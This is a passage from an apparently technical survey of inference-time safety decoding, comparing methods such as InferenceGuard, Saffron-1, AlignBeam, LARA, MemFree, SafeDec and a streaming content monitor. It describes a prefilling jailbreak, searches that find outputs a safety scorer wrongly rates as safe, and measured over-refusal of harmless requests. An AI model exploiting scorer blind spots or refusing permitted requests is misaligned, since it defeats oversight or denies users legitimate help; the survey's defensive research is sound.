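InferenceGuard starts each answer with a safety budget, set to 10 in the experiments by Ji and colleagues. In its standard setting, the decoder samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens in each round and keeps the best 32. It ranks partial texts that still have some budget left by helpfulness and gives the others a large fixed penalty. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only an ideal version of the search.

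The critic has about 0.7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the models it guides. Ji and colleagues trained it on five sampled answers to each of the 37,400 training prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF. It estimates the chance that the finished answer will stay within the budget and how helpful that answer will be. If the estimated chance is above 0.5, the decoder ranks the candidate by its estimated helpfulness. Otherwise the candidate gets the penalty. At the end of the answer, the actual costs replace the estimates.

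The penalty doesn't always remove a candidate. The beam has 32 places, so if only 20 of the 128 continuations pass, 12 penalised ones stay in it. The decoder retries only if none passes, and it does so only once.

Ji and colleagues tested two seven-billion-parameter models: Alpaca, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-v3. They counted an answer as safe if its total cost stayed within the budget, and measured helpfulness with a reward model. The best-of-N baseline samples N complete answers and returns the one with the best score.

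| Method | Alpaca: safe | Reward | Seconds | Beaver: safe | Reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-200 with the safety budget | 60.07% | 7.51 | 58 | 97.76% | 9.01 | 58 |
| Beam search with the safety budget | 58.89% | 8.29 | 39 | 97.36% | 10.31 | 39 |
| ARGS, guided by the cost model alone | 81.6% | 0.19 | 78 | 98.4% | 0.01 | 90 |
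| InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 | 99.7% | 10.26 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

These figures come from the first, 2025 version of the work. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*.

On Alpaca, the second attempt seems to improve safety much more than the critic does. The beam search in the table uses the same budget and number of samples as plain InferenceGuard and differs mainly in never making a second attempt. The second attempt would then account for 29 of the 32 points between beam search and the full system, and the critic for the other three. The extra safety came with lower helpfulness, although the reward stayed above that of the unfiltered model. Beaver usually generates a safe continuation at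 the first attempt, so the second attempt and the critic had little left to improve and did not measurably increase the time or lower the reward.

Retrying can also damage the prose. A failed round of 128 samples may include most of the common words for a given position, and the second attempt can't use them there. This may explain why the version with the critic refused a request about a cyberattack by warning that "this type conversation might have dangerous implications towards reality". The version without the critic refused the same request in fluent English.

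The cost model that guided the search also graded the answers, which makes the 100% result less conclusive. The prompts were direct requests, and Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work. The guarantee also assumes that costs are never negative, but most of the average costs they report are negative, so it would apply only if the decoder counted negative costs as zero.

### Over-optimising a safety score

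Comparing more candidates can make the results worse, because the search is more likely to find one that the scoring model wrongly rates as safe. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is harmful but contains a phrase that gives it the highest possible safety score. A single sample has a 0.1% chance of being that answer. Because the answer is selected whenever it appears among the candidates, best-of-10 returns it about 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time.

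In the InferenceGuard experiments, Ji and colleagues ran ARGS, which chooses one token at a time, with three different scores on Alpaca. Without a safety score, it had an average cost of 1.47 and a reward of 6.74. With a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, the cost fell to −0.85 and the reward to 3.21. With the cost model alone, the cost fell to −2.21, the lowest of any method on Alpaca, but the reward was only 0.19. One answer from this last setting begins, "There has yet, to date, been nobody who has demonstrated any knowledge". Such text may be harmless, but the cost model could not penalize it for being meaningless.

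A lower average cost didn't even guarantee fewer violations. ARGS exceeded the budget in 18% of its answers, compared with 9% for InferenceGuard with the critic, whose average cost was higher at −1.01. Something similar happened when Ji and colleagues gave Best-of-N a weighted sum and more samples:

| Samples per prompt | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.46 | 48.2% |
| 200 | −0.72 | 54.2% |
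| 500 | −1.27 | 52.2% |

Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 500 lowered the average cost but didn't raise the share of safe answers. Ji and colleagues note that the weighted methods keep making safe answers even safer. This lowers the average without fixing the answers that exceed the budget.

In both cases the score differs from the goal, and the same cost model measured both the score and the goal. It would be more worrying if the cost model gave a harmful answer a low cost, and that error would look like an improvement in these tables.

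Limiting the search can reduce over-optimisation. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the original model, so it rarely returns text that the model would almost never write. ARGS has no such limit, so it can choose a slightly unlikely token at every step and end up with a sentence that had almost no probability under the original model.

### Saffron-1 and the price of scoring every step

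Tree search, which includes beam search, explores several continuations of a partial text before choosing one. It has worked well for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and DeAL (2024) used search to steer text with reward scores. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether tree search helps with safety. They compared Best-of-N with a beam search and with DeAL, which they ran as Monte Carlo tree search, which can look several tokens ahead before committing to one.

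Qiu and colleagues generated text with Llama 3 8B and scored the candidates with Llama Guard 3 1B. They used a prefilling attack, which forces the answer to a harmful request to begin with compliant words such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:". The model then wrote up to 32 more tokens. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, Best-of-N reduced the attack's success rate to around 50%, compared with around 70% for beam search and 80% for DeAL.

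The difference comes largely from the number of calls to the scoring model. A beam of four texts with four possible next tokens each needs 16 calls per step, or 512 for a 32-token answer, while Best-of-4 needs four in total. Llama Guard 3 1B has an eighth as many parameters as the model it was checking, but hundreds of calls still take computation that Best-of-N could use to generate more answers. Qiu and colleagues add that search on reasoning tasks can often check an answer by seeing whether several attempts agree, but that this doesn't work for open-ended requests.

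They also claim that exploring more makes tree search less efficient. When beam search considered four next tokens per text instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78% to 56%, while the computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. To combine the two changes, they used this measure:

efficiency = log(computation limit / computation used) / attack success rate

With the study's limit of 500 trillion operations, widening the search cut efficiency from 1.80 to 0.80. But with a limit of 5,000 trillion, the same two runs would score 4.75 and 4.89, and the wider search would look better. The sample was also small, possibly only 32 prompts, since all four success rates in this part of the study are multiples of 1/32. The comparison at equal computation is better evidence that ordinary tree search is wasteful here.

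Saffron-1 reduces the number of calls to the scoring model. An ordinary scoring model reads a partial text and returns one number, but Qiu and colleagues adapted Llama Guard 3 1B to return a separate number for every token that could come next. Saffron-1 therefore needs one call per partial text instead of one per candidate. The beam in the example needs four calls per step instead of 16, and considering more tokens adds no calls.

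To train this model, Qiu and colleagues first had the original Llama Guard score about four million partial texts from HH-RLHF. A training text shows only one next token at each position, so the model is given a correct value for only one of its many predictions and has to extrapolate the rest. This can lead to over-optimisation, because a search for the highest of many uncertain predictions tends to pick one that is too high. They therefore consider only the tokens that nucleus sampling would allow, and add a constraint to keep the search away from tokens unlike those in the training data.

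From the remaining tokens, Saffron-1 keeps the candidates with the highest predicted safety. Like SafeBeam, it has no fixed safety threshold. It uses the language model's probabilities only to choose which tokens to compare.

Qiu and colleagues report that Saffron-1 had a considerably lower attack success rate than Best-of-N with the same amount of computation. Saffron-1 is fast partly because it caches calculations and reuses them for partial texts with the same opening. Its attack success rate was still lower when Best-of-N used this cache too, so the cache alone doesn't explain the difference.

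### AlignBeam

A scoring model can choose only among the candidates that the text model proposes. If training on medical or financial text has undone the text model's safety training, few of those candidates may be safe. AlignBeam (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) addresses this by letting a small, safety-trained model, the anchor, influence the opening of the answer. The experiments use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the anchor.

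The two models often divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't line up. AlignBeam takes the anchor's 50 most probable next tokens, turns each into text and looks for the same text among the first model's tokens. About 12% of the anchor's tokens have no single counterpart when the models come from different families, and the standard version drops them. For the others, the decoder mixes the two probabilities:

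new weight = α × P(anchor) + (1 − α) × P(model)

Suppose α is 0.5, and the anchor gives "I", the likely start of a refusal, a probability of 0.60 while the medical model gives it 0.05. Its new weight is 0.33. If "First" has a probability of 0.001 from the anchor and 0.40 from the medical model, its new weight is 0.20, so the answer will probably begin with "I".

This method rejects some tokens as well as reweighting others. Any token outside the anchor's top 50 gets zero weight, however high its probability under the medical model. This may partly explain why the exact value of α mattered little once it reached 0.5.

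The decoder starts one text from each of the K best first tokens and normally extends each text with mixed probabilities up to the sixth token. The original model alone then finishes each text. With K = 3, a judge rates the finished answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5 and returns the safest one rated 2.5 or lower. The printed algorithm doesn't define an output if all three score above 2.5. The search never drops one text in favor of another, so this step is closer to Best-of-3 with different openings than to ordinary beam search.

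Averaged over five models, AlignBeam raised the share of harmful requests refused from 38.1% to 91.5% on AdvBench and from 25.9% to 76.4% on HarmBench's standard requests. On WildJailbreak, a collection of longer and more elaborate attacks, the average rose by only 1.5 points to 21.0%, and the finance model's refusal rate fell by 9.5 points. A plausible reason is that the anchor also fails to recognize these prompts as harmful.

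Chawla and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases, and did not use the judge that selects answers to grade them. They call their count conservative because it misses safe answers that don't refuse, but it can also make the improvement look larger. For Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench and HarmBench combined, refusals rose by about 74 points, while the share of answers that the benchmarks' own judges accepted rose by only about 48. They attribute the gap to the judges accepting the unfiltered model's incoherent answers as harmless. Phrase matching can also count a harmful answer as a refusal, because a model can refuse and then comply. The mathematics model did this after six mixed tokens, so they used 20 for that model.

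A second test varied how many tokens the anchor influenced. On Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 17.5% to 30.4% when the decoder used several beams without mixed steps. Three mixed steps raised it to 92.7% and more steps added little, which suggests that whether this model complies depends largely on the first few words.

The contribution of the extra beams is less clear. Chawla and colleagues write that one beam without a judge achieves about 80% of the safety gain with twice the normal computation, and that three beams with the judge achieve the full gain with about five times the normal computation. In a later robustness test, however, dropping to one beam left refusals of harmful requests unchanged or slightly higher. The only drawback was that refusals rose by 6.4 points on XSTest, a test of excessive caution. If that result is typical, the extra beams mainly prevent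 unnecessary refusals.

In another ablation, Chawla and colleagues replaced the anchor with a version of the same size that had no safety training. AlignBeam still refused roughly 25% to 52% of harmful requests, and the safety-trained anchor added about 25 points. They conclude that beam search and the anchor's safety training each supply about half of the gain. But the replacement probably contributed some of the refusals, since Qwen3-8B-Base, a related model without such training, refused about 92% of AdvBench requests without AlignBeam. The ablation therefore shows that the anchor's safety training helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of beam search.

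The anchor's caution also affects answers to harmless requests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, where a hard prefix is a fixed, cautious opening to every answer.

| Method | Harmful requests refused, HarmBench | Harmful requests refused, AdvBench | Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests refused, JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 15.0% | 17.5% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
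| Hard prefix | 82.0% | 97.7% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard on finished answers | 98.2% | 99.4% | 34.6% | 39.0% |
| AlignBeam, three beams | 79.6% | 94.4% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

AlignBeam refused fewer harmless requests than Llama Guard, which blocks the finished answer, but also stopped fewer harmful ones. The hard prefix, a fixed opening, stopped slightly more harmful requests than AlignBeam with much less computation, and its refusal rate on harmless requests was only one to three percentage points higher. On XSTest, AlignBeam raised refusals from 5.6% to 40.0%, though some of these may be correct because the test also includes unsafe requests.

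Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on two ordinary tasks, school mathematics and medical questions. Chawla and colleagues measured this with one beam, although they used three in the safety tests. The medical model's accuracy was already only 13.1%, so that test could hardly have shown a large drop.

### LARA and the weight of a safety constraint

Many methods that combine helpfulness and safety need a number for how much safety should count. Ji and colleagues used 5 for most of their weighted baselines. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate it from examples. Their method, LARA, doesn't define a new search. It supplies an existing one with the score

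reward − λ × cost

where λ is the smallest weight that keeps the average cost within a chosen budget. To find it, LARA takes a small set of prompts, samples several answers to each from the unfiltered model and gives every answer a weight of

exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)

A large β limits how far the scores can move the output away from the original model, so it also limits over-optimisation. Raising λ never increases the weighted average cost, so a computer can find the right value of λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

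Suppose the model gives two answers with equal probability. The first has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and the second has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The budget is an average cost of 0, and β is 1. With λ = 0, the first answer gets 73% of the weight and the average cost is 1.19. With λ = 1, the first answer gets 12% and the average cost is −0.64. The average cost reaches the budget of 0 at λ ≈ 0.56, where the first answer still gets a third of the weight.

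LARA's constraint is therefore much looser than a limit on each answer, because a system can meet it while giving some users harmful answers if its other answers are safe enough to compensate.

The calculation also assumes that the decoder chooses among complete answers. A decoder that chooses token by token would need to average over every possible continuation of each token, the same intractable sum as in the value function. Such decoders apply the score to unfinished text instead, and Chittepu and colleagues describe λ in that setting as a principled heuristic without an exact guarantee. Even Best-of-N doesn't follow the calculated weights precisely. In the example, it would return the second answer whenever that answer was among the samples, so with eight samples it would return the first answer only 0.4% of the time.

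In their experiments, Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other decoding methods and came close to methods that retrain the model. This fits the theory, because both scores and the calibrated weight apply to complete answers. The InferenceGuard results partly support the case for Best-of-N. On Alpaca, Best-of-200 and beam search with the same safety budget were about equally safe, but beam search was faster and its answers had a higher reward. Choosing among whole answers is a hard baseline to beat for any search that scores partial text, especially when the scoring model takes a lot of compute to run.

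*Safety Game* (2026) treats the same trade-off as a game between two players with opposed interests, and uses linear programming to calculate how often to give a safe but uninformative answer rather than a helpful but riskier one. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it can also work with hosted models.

LARA's weight λ depends on the prompts used to calculate it, as a conformal threshold does. If those prompts are mostly harmless, even a small λ may keep the average cost within the budget. Users who mainly send dangerous requests could then raise the average cost well above the budget.

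## Experiments with exact rules for code, copied text and robot actions

When a similarity check, a probe or a cost model lets harmful text through, it is hard to tell whether the validator misjudged the text or its developers gave it the wrong thing to look for. Exact rules make the two errors easier to separate, because a program can decide with certainty whether code contains a banned function, whether ten tokens in a row occur in a training set, or whether a position lies inside a forbidden area, just as PICARD's parser could for invalid SQL. In experiments with such rules, decoders almost always followed the written rules, but some of the harm the rules were meant to prevent still occurred.

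### Security rules for generated code

Models that learn to program from public code also learn its security flaws. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark to test whether a decoder can keep those flaws out. Its 91 tasks in C, C++ and Python cover 34 entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. For each task, Fu and colleagues listed phrases that a secure program must or must not contain.

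| Flaw | Required phrase | Banned phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Writing past the end of a buffer | `snprintf` | `sprintf` |
| Running code hidden in a data file | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Reading outside an array | `if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})`, with the names filled in | none |
| Treating a user's input as a database command | none | any of several ways to paste a variable into a string |
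| Using memory after releasing it | none | `buffer` |

A decoder has to treat banned and required phrases differently. It can safely reject a token that would complete a banned phrase, because later tokens can't remove the phrase. But it has to wait until the program ends before rejecting it for lacking a required phrase. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points out that a program that has not yet cleaned up untrusted input may still do so later.

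The decoder in this study, Constrained Beam Sampling, rejects banned phrases and inserts required ones. It keeps 25 partial programs. At each step it samples extensions that avoid the banned phrases and forces some programs to continue with the next token of a required phrase. It then groups the candidates by how much of the required text they contain, as grid beam search does, and keeps the most probable from each group. Fu and colleagues added sampling because plain beam search returns a single program, which was often wrong or vulnerable.

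### Why the code must also work

The main earlier method, SVEN, uses prefix tuning. It trains a short set of numbers that steers the model towards secure code. Its developers removed duplicate programs and those that didn't compile, then counted the share of the rest that were secure. If a model writes the same vulnerable program nine times and a secure one once, this measure gives 50%. It also counts programs that do nothing as secure. Asked for code to check whether a web address responds, the SVEN model wrote only comments. For another task it produced the database query "SELECT?", which can't be exploited but also can't run.

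Fu and colleagues replaced this measure with secure-pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs is both secure and correct:

secure-pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of programs generated for a task, s is the number that are both correct and secure, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. A program is correct if it passes the task's unit tests, and secure if two static analysers, which search code for known flaws without running it, find none. If three of ten programs are both correct and secure, secure-pass@1 is 30% and secure-pass@5 is 92%.

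| Model and decoding | Correct | Secure and correct (secure-pass@1) | Secure by the older measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B, nucleus sampling | 49.9% | 26.1% | 53.7% |
| CodeGen-2.7B, beam sampling | 61.4% | 33.8% | 54.1% |
| CodeGen-2.7B, constrained | 61.1% | 51.3% | 79.1% |
| SVEN (tuned CodeGen), nucleus sampling | 43.0% | 29.1% | 71.9% |
| SVEN, beam sampling | 55.2% | 36.3% | 67.4% |
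| SVEN, constrained | 54.2% | 46.3% | 79.4% |
| CodeLlama-34B, beam sampling | 81.7% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
| CodeLlama-34B, constrained | 69.8% | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4, nucleus sampling | 70.1% | 47.5% | 63.7% |

With nucleus sampling, prefix tuning led by 18 points on the older measure but by only 3 on the new one, because the tuned model wrote fewer working programs. The constraints raised CodeGen's score by 17.5 points compared with the same beam sampling without them, with almost no loss of correctness. CodeLlama gained 12 points in secure-pass@1, but its share of correct programs fell by 12 points.

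The constrained decoder had two advantages in this comparison. It was given the name of the safe function for each task, while GPT-4 and SVEN were not. Fu and colleagues also used it to generate up to 100 programs per task, stopping once ten met the constraints, but did not select the other methods' programs this way. A fairer control would put the required phrases in the prompt, or generate 100 programs without constraints and keep those that obey the rule. The study includes neither, so it shows that the phrases help but not how much of the benefit comes from enforcing them during decoding.

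Prefix tuning did worst on flaws missing from its training data, where its secure-pass@1 fell from 51.1% to 27.9%. Constrained CodeGen scored 44.3% on the same 58 tasks. Its overall result implies that it scored about 64% on the other 33 tasks, so the flaws missing from the training data were harder for both methods, and a failure to generalise explains only part of prefix tuning's drop.

### Secure phrases in insecure programs

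All the programs counted in the constrained rows obey their rules, but by the older measure 21% to 28% of those that compile still contain a flaw. The share may be slightly lower, because a task scores zero if no program meets its constraints. Part of the reason for the remaining flaws is that a required phrase can appear in the wrong place. A program that checks whether a pointer is valid only after using it satisfies the rule but can still crash. One task requires only the function `memcpy`, which can write past the end of a buffer if given the wrong length. The rule against using released memory is too broad, because it bans the word "buffer" from the rest of the program, including harmless uses.

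A type checker allows a stricter test. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes a decoder that keeps a token only if the program so far can still be completed as a well-typed one, in which every operation receives the kind of data it expects. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), such checks increased the median time per program by 20% to 60%. But a well-typed program can still send a password to a stranger, and no comparable test exists for whether an unfinished program can still become secure.

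Some newer methods work on the whole program at once, so they don't have to judge unfinished programs. Fu and colleagues tried this with MuCoLa, which adjusts all the tokens together in small steps. On StarCoder2-3B, it produced correct code 46% of the time, compared with 71% for Constrained Beam Sampling, partly because it confused similar punctuation such as square and round brackets.

Diffusion language models, which refine a full draft over many steps, suit the idea better. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the MDFI method produced functional and secure code 34.3% of the time on the CWEval benchmark and 24.7% on LLMSecEval+. Asking an ordinary left-to-right model for a second complete program did slightly better, at 39.8% and 26.0%. So for secure code, checking a finished program and requesting another is a strong alternative to intervening during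 generation, although it takes a second full pass.

*Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) argues that late intervention is difficult in ordinary decoding because a model that has written an insecure passage cannot remove it, and so tends to continue in a way that fits the mistake. Rollback would allow the passage to be removed, but only if the validator detects the mistake.

### How MemFree blocks copied text

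Copied text is easier to define than insecure code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) presents MemFree, a decoder with the rule that no ten consecutive tokens may match a sequence in the training data. Each time MemFree considers a new token, it looks up the ten-token sequence ending in that token. If it finds a match, it sets the token's probability to zero and tries another. Any longer copy contains a ten-token one, so this lookup also blocks longer copies.

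The experiment used GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Searching all of it at every step would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To store a sequence, the program uses seven functions to compute seven positions in the row and sets the bits there to one. To look up a sequence, it computes the positions the same way and checks those bits. If any bit is zero, the sequence is not in the set. If all seven are one, it probably is, although other sequences may have set those bits.

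A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence but sometimes blocks a new one. Its size depends on how often its user will accept such a mistake:

number of bits = −N × ln(f) / (ln 2)²

where N is the number of stored sequences and f is the rate of false matches. At a rate of 1%, each sequence takes about 9.6 bits, however long it is. Ippolito and colleagues stored only sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models mostly memorise repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

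### Near-copies that survive the filter

Given openings from its training data, the Pile, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the original continuation exactly in more than 12,000 cases without MemFree and in four with it. MemFree's filter did not contain those four passages because they occur fewer than ten times in the Pile.

Near-copies were much more common. Ippolito and colleagues compared each continuation with the original using BLEU, a measure of text overlap from machine translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treated scores above 0.75 as substantial copying, but also found memorised text at some lower scores. With the filter on, similarity stayed near 0.6 for models of every size, which was well below the larger models' scores without it but still far from original writing.

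The rule explains the result, because it requires only one different token in every ten. A 50-token passage can therefore match the original in 45 places and still pass. Most of the filtered texts needed fewer than five changes. After a rejection, the text so far is still almost identical to the memorised passage, so the model's most probable continuation usually returns to it, which is the effect of late rejection described earlier. When a model assigns a high probability to a forbidden text, taking the most probable token that passes tends to produce text that only just satisfies the rule.

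Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in the filter that GitHub offered for its code assistant, Copilot. The filter checked finished suggestions, but it sometimes passed code nearly identical to the original because of ordinary differences in style between the prompt and the original.

*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) later tested MemFree on news articles and other text. In many cases the exact-match filter only split one long match into several shorter ones. In others it left little shared wording, but the meaning stayed close to the original. The forced changes also introduced errors. In one output, "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season".

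The filter also blocks text that nobody would call copied. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers of standard language tests against it. At least one blocked sequence appeared in 89% of summaries of US bills and 19% of short news summaries, but in only 1% of answers to a reading test, most of which are shorter than ten tokens. Many of these matches are coincidental. A 100-token text contains 91 ten-token sequences, and if each has a 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is about 60%. Matches appeared in 99.6% of a set of Russian descriptions, because the model's vocabulary splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens cover only a short phrase.

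Each match forces only one token to change, which usually does little damage but may make a name or date wrong. The similarity check in LLMSafeGuard's book-copying test may instead reject original text on the same subject.

### Temporal logic for robot actions

Generalist robot models choose actions much as language models choose words. They receive camera images and an instruction such as "find an alarm clock", then give each possible movement a probability. In *SafeDec*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues reject unsafe movements as the model chooses.

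They write the safety rules in Signal Temporal Logic. A rule in this language consists of inequalities about the robot's state, such as its position, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Operators for "always", "eventually" and "until" add conditions over time. The two rules in the experiments were:

- always (outside zone 1 and outside zone 2 and so on)
- always (inside room 1 or inside room 2 or so on)

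The logic also gives each state a robustness value, which measures how clearly the state satisfies the rule. The value is positive if the state complies and negative if it doesn't. A rule made of parts joined by "and" has the lowest robustness of those parts, and one joined by "or" has the highest. If a robot must avoid two forbidden zones and is 0.4 metres from one and 0.1 metres from the other, its robustness is therefore 0.1.

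For each possible action, a simple model of the robot's motion predicts its next position. The hard version of SafeDec assigns zero probability to any action that would break the rule. The soft version keeps every action but adds to each one's score a bonus that grows exponentially with robustness. A third method, included for comparison, leaves decoding unchanged and replaces any unsafe action from the robot model with a turn on the spot.

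*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) tested three navigation models in simulated homes, with 200 episodes per setting. The figures below come from the first version of the paper. The hard version of constrained decoding and the turn on the spot both had no violations.

| Rule and model | Violations, unfiltered | Violations, soft | Task success, unfiltered | Success, turn on the spot | Success, hard | Success, soft |
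|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid zones, SPOC | 28.0% | 7.0% | 82.5% | 72.0% | 72.5% | 76.0% |
| Avoid zones, Flare | 24.5% | 17.0% | 82.0% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Avoid zones, PoliFormer | 23.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Stay in rooms, SPOC | 22.0% | 4.5% | 81.5% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Stay in rooms, Flare | 32.0% | 20.0% | 81.0% | 66.5% | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| Stay in rooms, PoliFormer | 27.0% | 14.5% | 81.5% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% |

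Hard rejection lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 points, a wider range than the 5 to 10 given in the study's text. It did better than the fixed fallback of turning on the spot in all six settings, by 0.5 to 5 points. With 200 episodes, each success rate has a margin of error of about five points, so each of these differences is weak evidence alone, but their consistent direction suggests that continuing with the model's next choice is better than a fixed fallback. The soft version lowered success less than hard rejection in every setting but left 20% to 69% of the violations.

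The guarantee in *SafeDec* holds "under assumed dynamics": the robot must move as the motion model predicts, and the estimate of its position must be accurate. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about one centimetre and one degree per step, compliance fell slightly. Both conditions are easier to meet in a simulator than in a real home.

### Safe actions that lead nowhere

SafeDec checks where an action leads next but doesn't check whether the robot can still finish its task from there. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls an action a safe dead end if it passes the local check but leaves the robot's model no chance of completing the task safely. In one episode, chosen as an illustration, the robot had to find an apple. The unfiltered model failed, with a safety cost of 23. SafeDec's soft version had a safety cost of 3 but ended the episode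 early without reaching the apple. If safety cost is the only measure, giving up looks like the best result, just as a program containing only comments looks secure.

In its simplest form, their ideal remedy is the exact conditioning described earlier, with a value function that gives the chance of finishing the task within the safety budget. That chance is harder to estimate for a robot than for text, because a robot's next state depends on its surroundings as well as its action, while adding a token fully determines the next partial text.

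The practical version, VICS-G, uses a rough estimate and intervenes only when a separate check detects a problem. Across six simulated settings, it lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and task success stayed within 2.5 points of the unfiltered model's. It does not guarantee that the robot will obey the rule, and if the check misses a dead end, the decoder never considers the alternatives.

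Rules about written plans are easier to enforce in full. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) turns a rule into a finite automaton, a set of permitted states and moves used to check a plan one token at a time. The decoder gives zero probability to any token that would make a valid plan impossible. With this method, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 outscored every model on the leaderboard of a household planning benchmark, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3 more than eight times as large. Part of the benchmark score measures correct syntax and a sensible order of steps, so the rule and the goal are largely the same here.

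### Translating an intention into a rule

Engineers wrote SafeDec's zones by hand, but other systems derive their rules from ordinary language, which adds a translation step that no checker can verify. SELP, a 2025 planning system by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, has a language model translate a command into several logical formulas. SELP then groups the formulas that mean the same thing and uses one from the largest group. The decoder enforces that formula exactly, so if most of the translations misread the command in the same way, it enforces the wrong rule.

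*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also puts a formal specification between the instruction and the robot, and uses it to monitor the robot and revise its plan. The system safely completed 80% of 49 combinations of task and constraint. In tests on a real tabletop, its rate of safe success was up to 45 percentage points higher than that of a system without specifications. Explicit rules can therefore help considerably even when no guarantee covers the whole process from instruction to movement.

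Broader rules catch more of the intended harm but also reject more harmless outputs. For example, MemFree could block shorter sequences, but Ippolito and colleagues expect this to lower scores on standard tests, because more correct answers would contain a blocked phrase. A narrow rule can also block everything it covers and still miss a related danger. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors decoding to stop a model from recommending software packages that don't exist, because attackers could create packages under the invented names. A malicious package that already exists would pass such a check.

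The 2026 position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* distinguishes between obeying physical limits, choosing an action that suits the situation, and respecting what people intend and expect. Forbidden zones address only the physical limits. A robot that carries a pan of boiling water into a child's bedroom complies with SafeDec's rules as long as it stays in the permitted rooms. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for several layers of safeguards that take context into account, because of cases like this and because people can trick robots into unsafe actions. Such safeguards have to judge meaning, so they can make the validator errors that exact rules avoid.

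## Tests of how well validators judge unfinished text

A validator in the decoding loop has to judge text before it is finished, and the opening can be misleading. The words "Vaccines cause autism" make a false claim, but they can also begin the sentence "'Vaccines cause autism' is a claim that large studies have refuted." Quotations, denials and warnings often start with the same words as the harmful text they oppose. Harmful text can also have a harmless opening. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then gives a step-by-step guide for people who want to do it anyway.

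Most safety classifiers are trained on complete answers with one label each, so they aren't trained to judge what an opening is likely to lead to. The right label for a fragment is also unclear. A harmless opening has a low value, meaning a low chance of a safe ending, if it will probably lead to dangerous instructions. Some validators are trained to recognise harm that has already appeared and others to predict it, and test scores often don't separate the two abilities.

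### A monitor trained on partial answers

Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts with answers, to train a classifier on unfinished text. A language model labelled every sentence as harmful or harmless. Li and colleagues then marked content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful in each harmful sentence.

Their classifier, the streaming content monitor (SCM), gives each token a harm score as the answer grows. It stops the answer once four tokens have exceeded a threshold. During training, a second scorer judges the whole answer, and a penalty links the two:

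penalty = −log(1 − h + h × t)

Here h is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and t is the highest token score. If h is 0.9 and t is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If t rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. The monitor therefore learns to give at least one token a high score in any answer that the second scorer rates as harmful.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on whole answers and then ran them after every token.

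| Classifier | When it checks | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer classifier, 1.5 billion parameters | at the end | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Same classifier | after every token | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| SCM, 1.5 billion | after every token | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Whole-answer classifier, 7 billion | at the end | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| Same classifier | after every token | 36.8% | 1.6% |
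| SCM, 7 billion | after every token | 2.3% | 2.8% |

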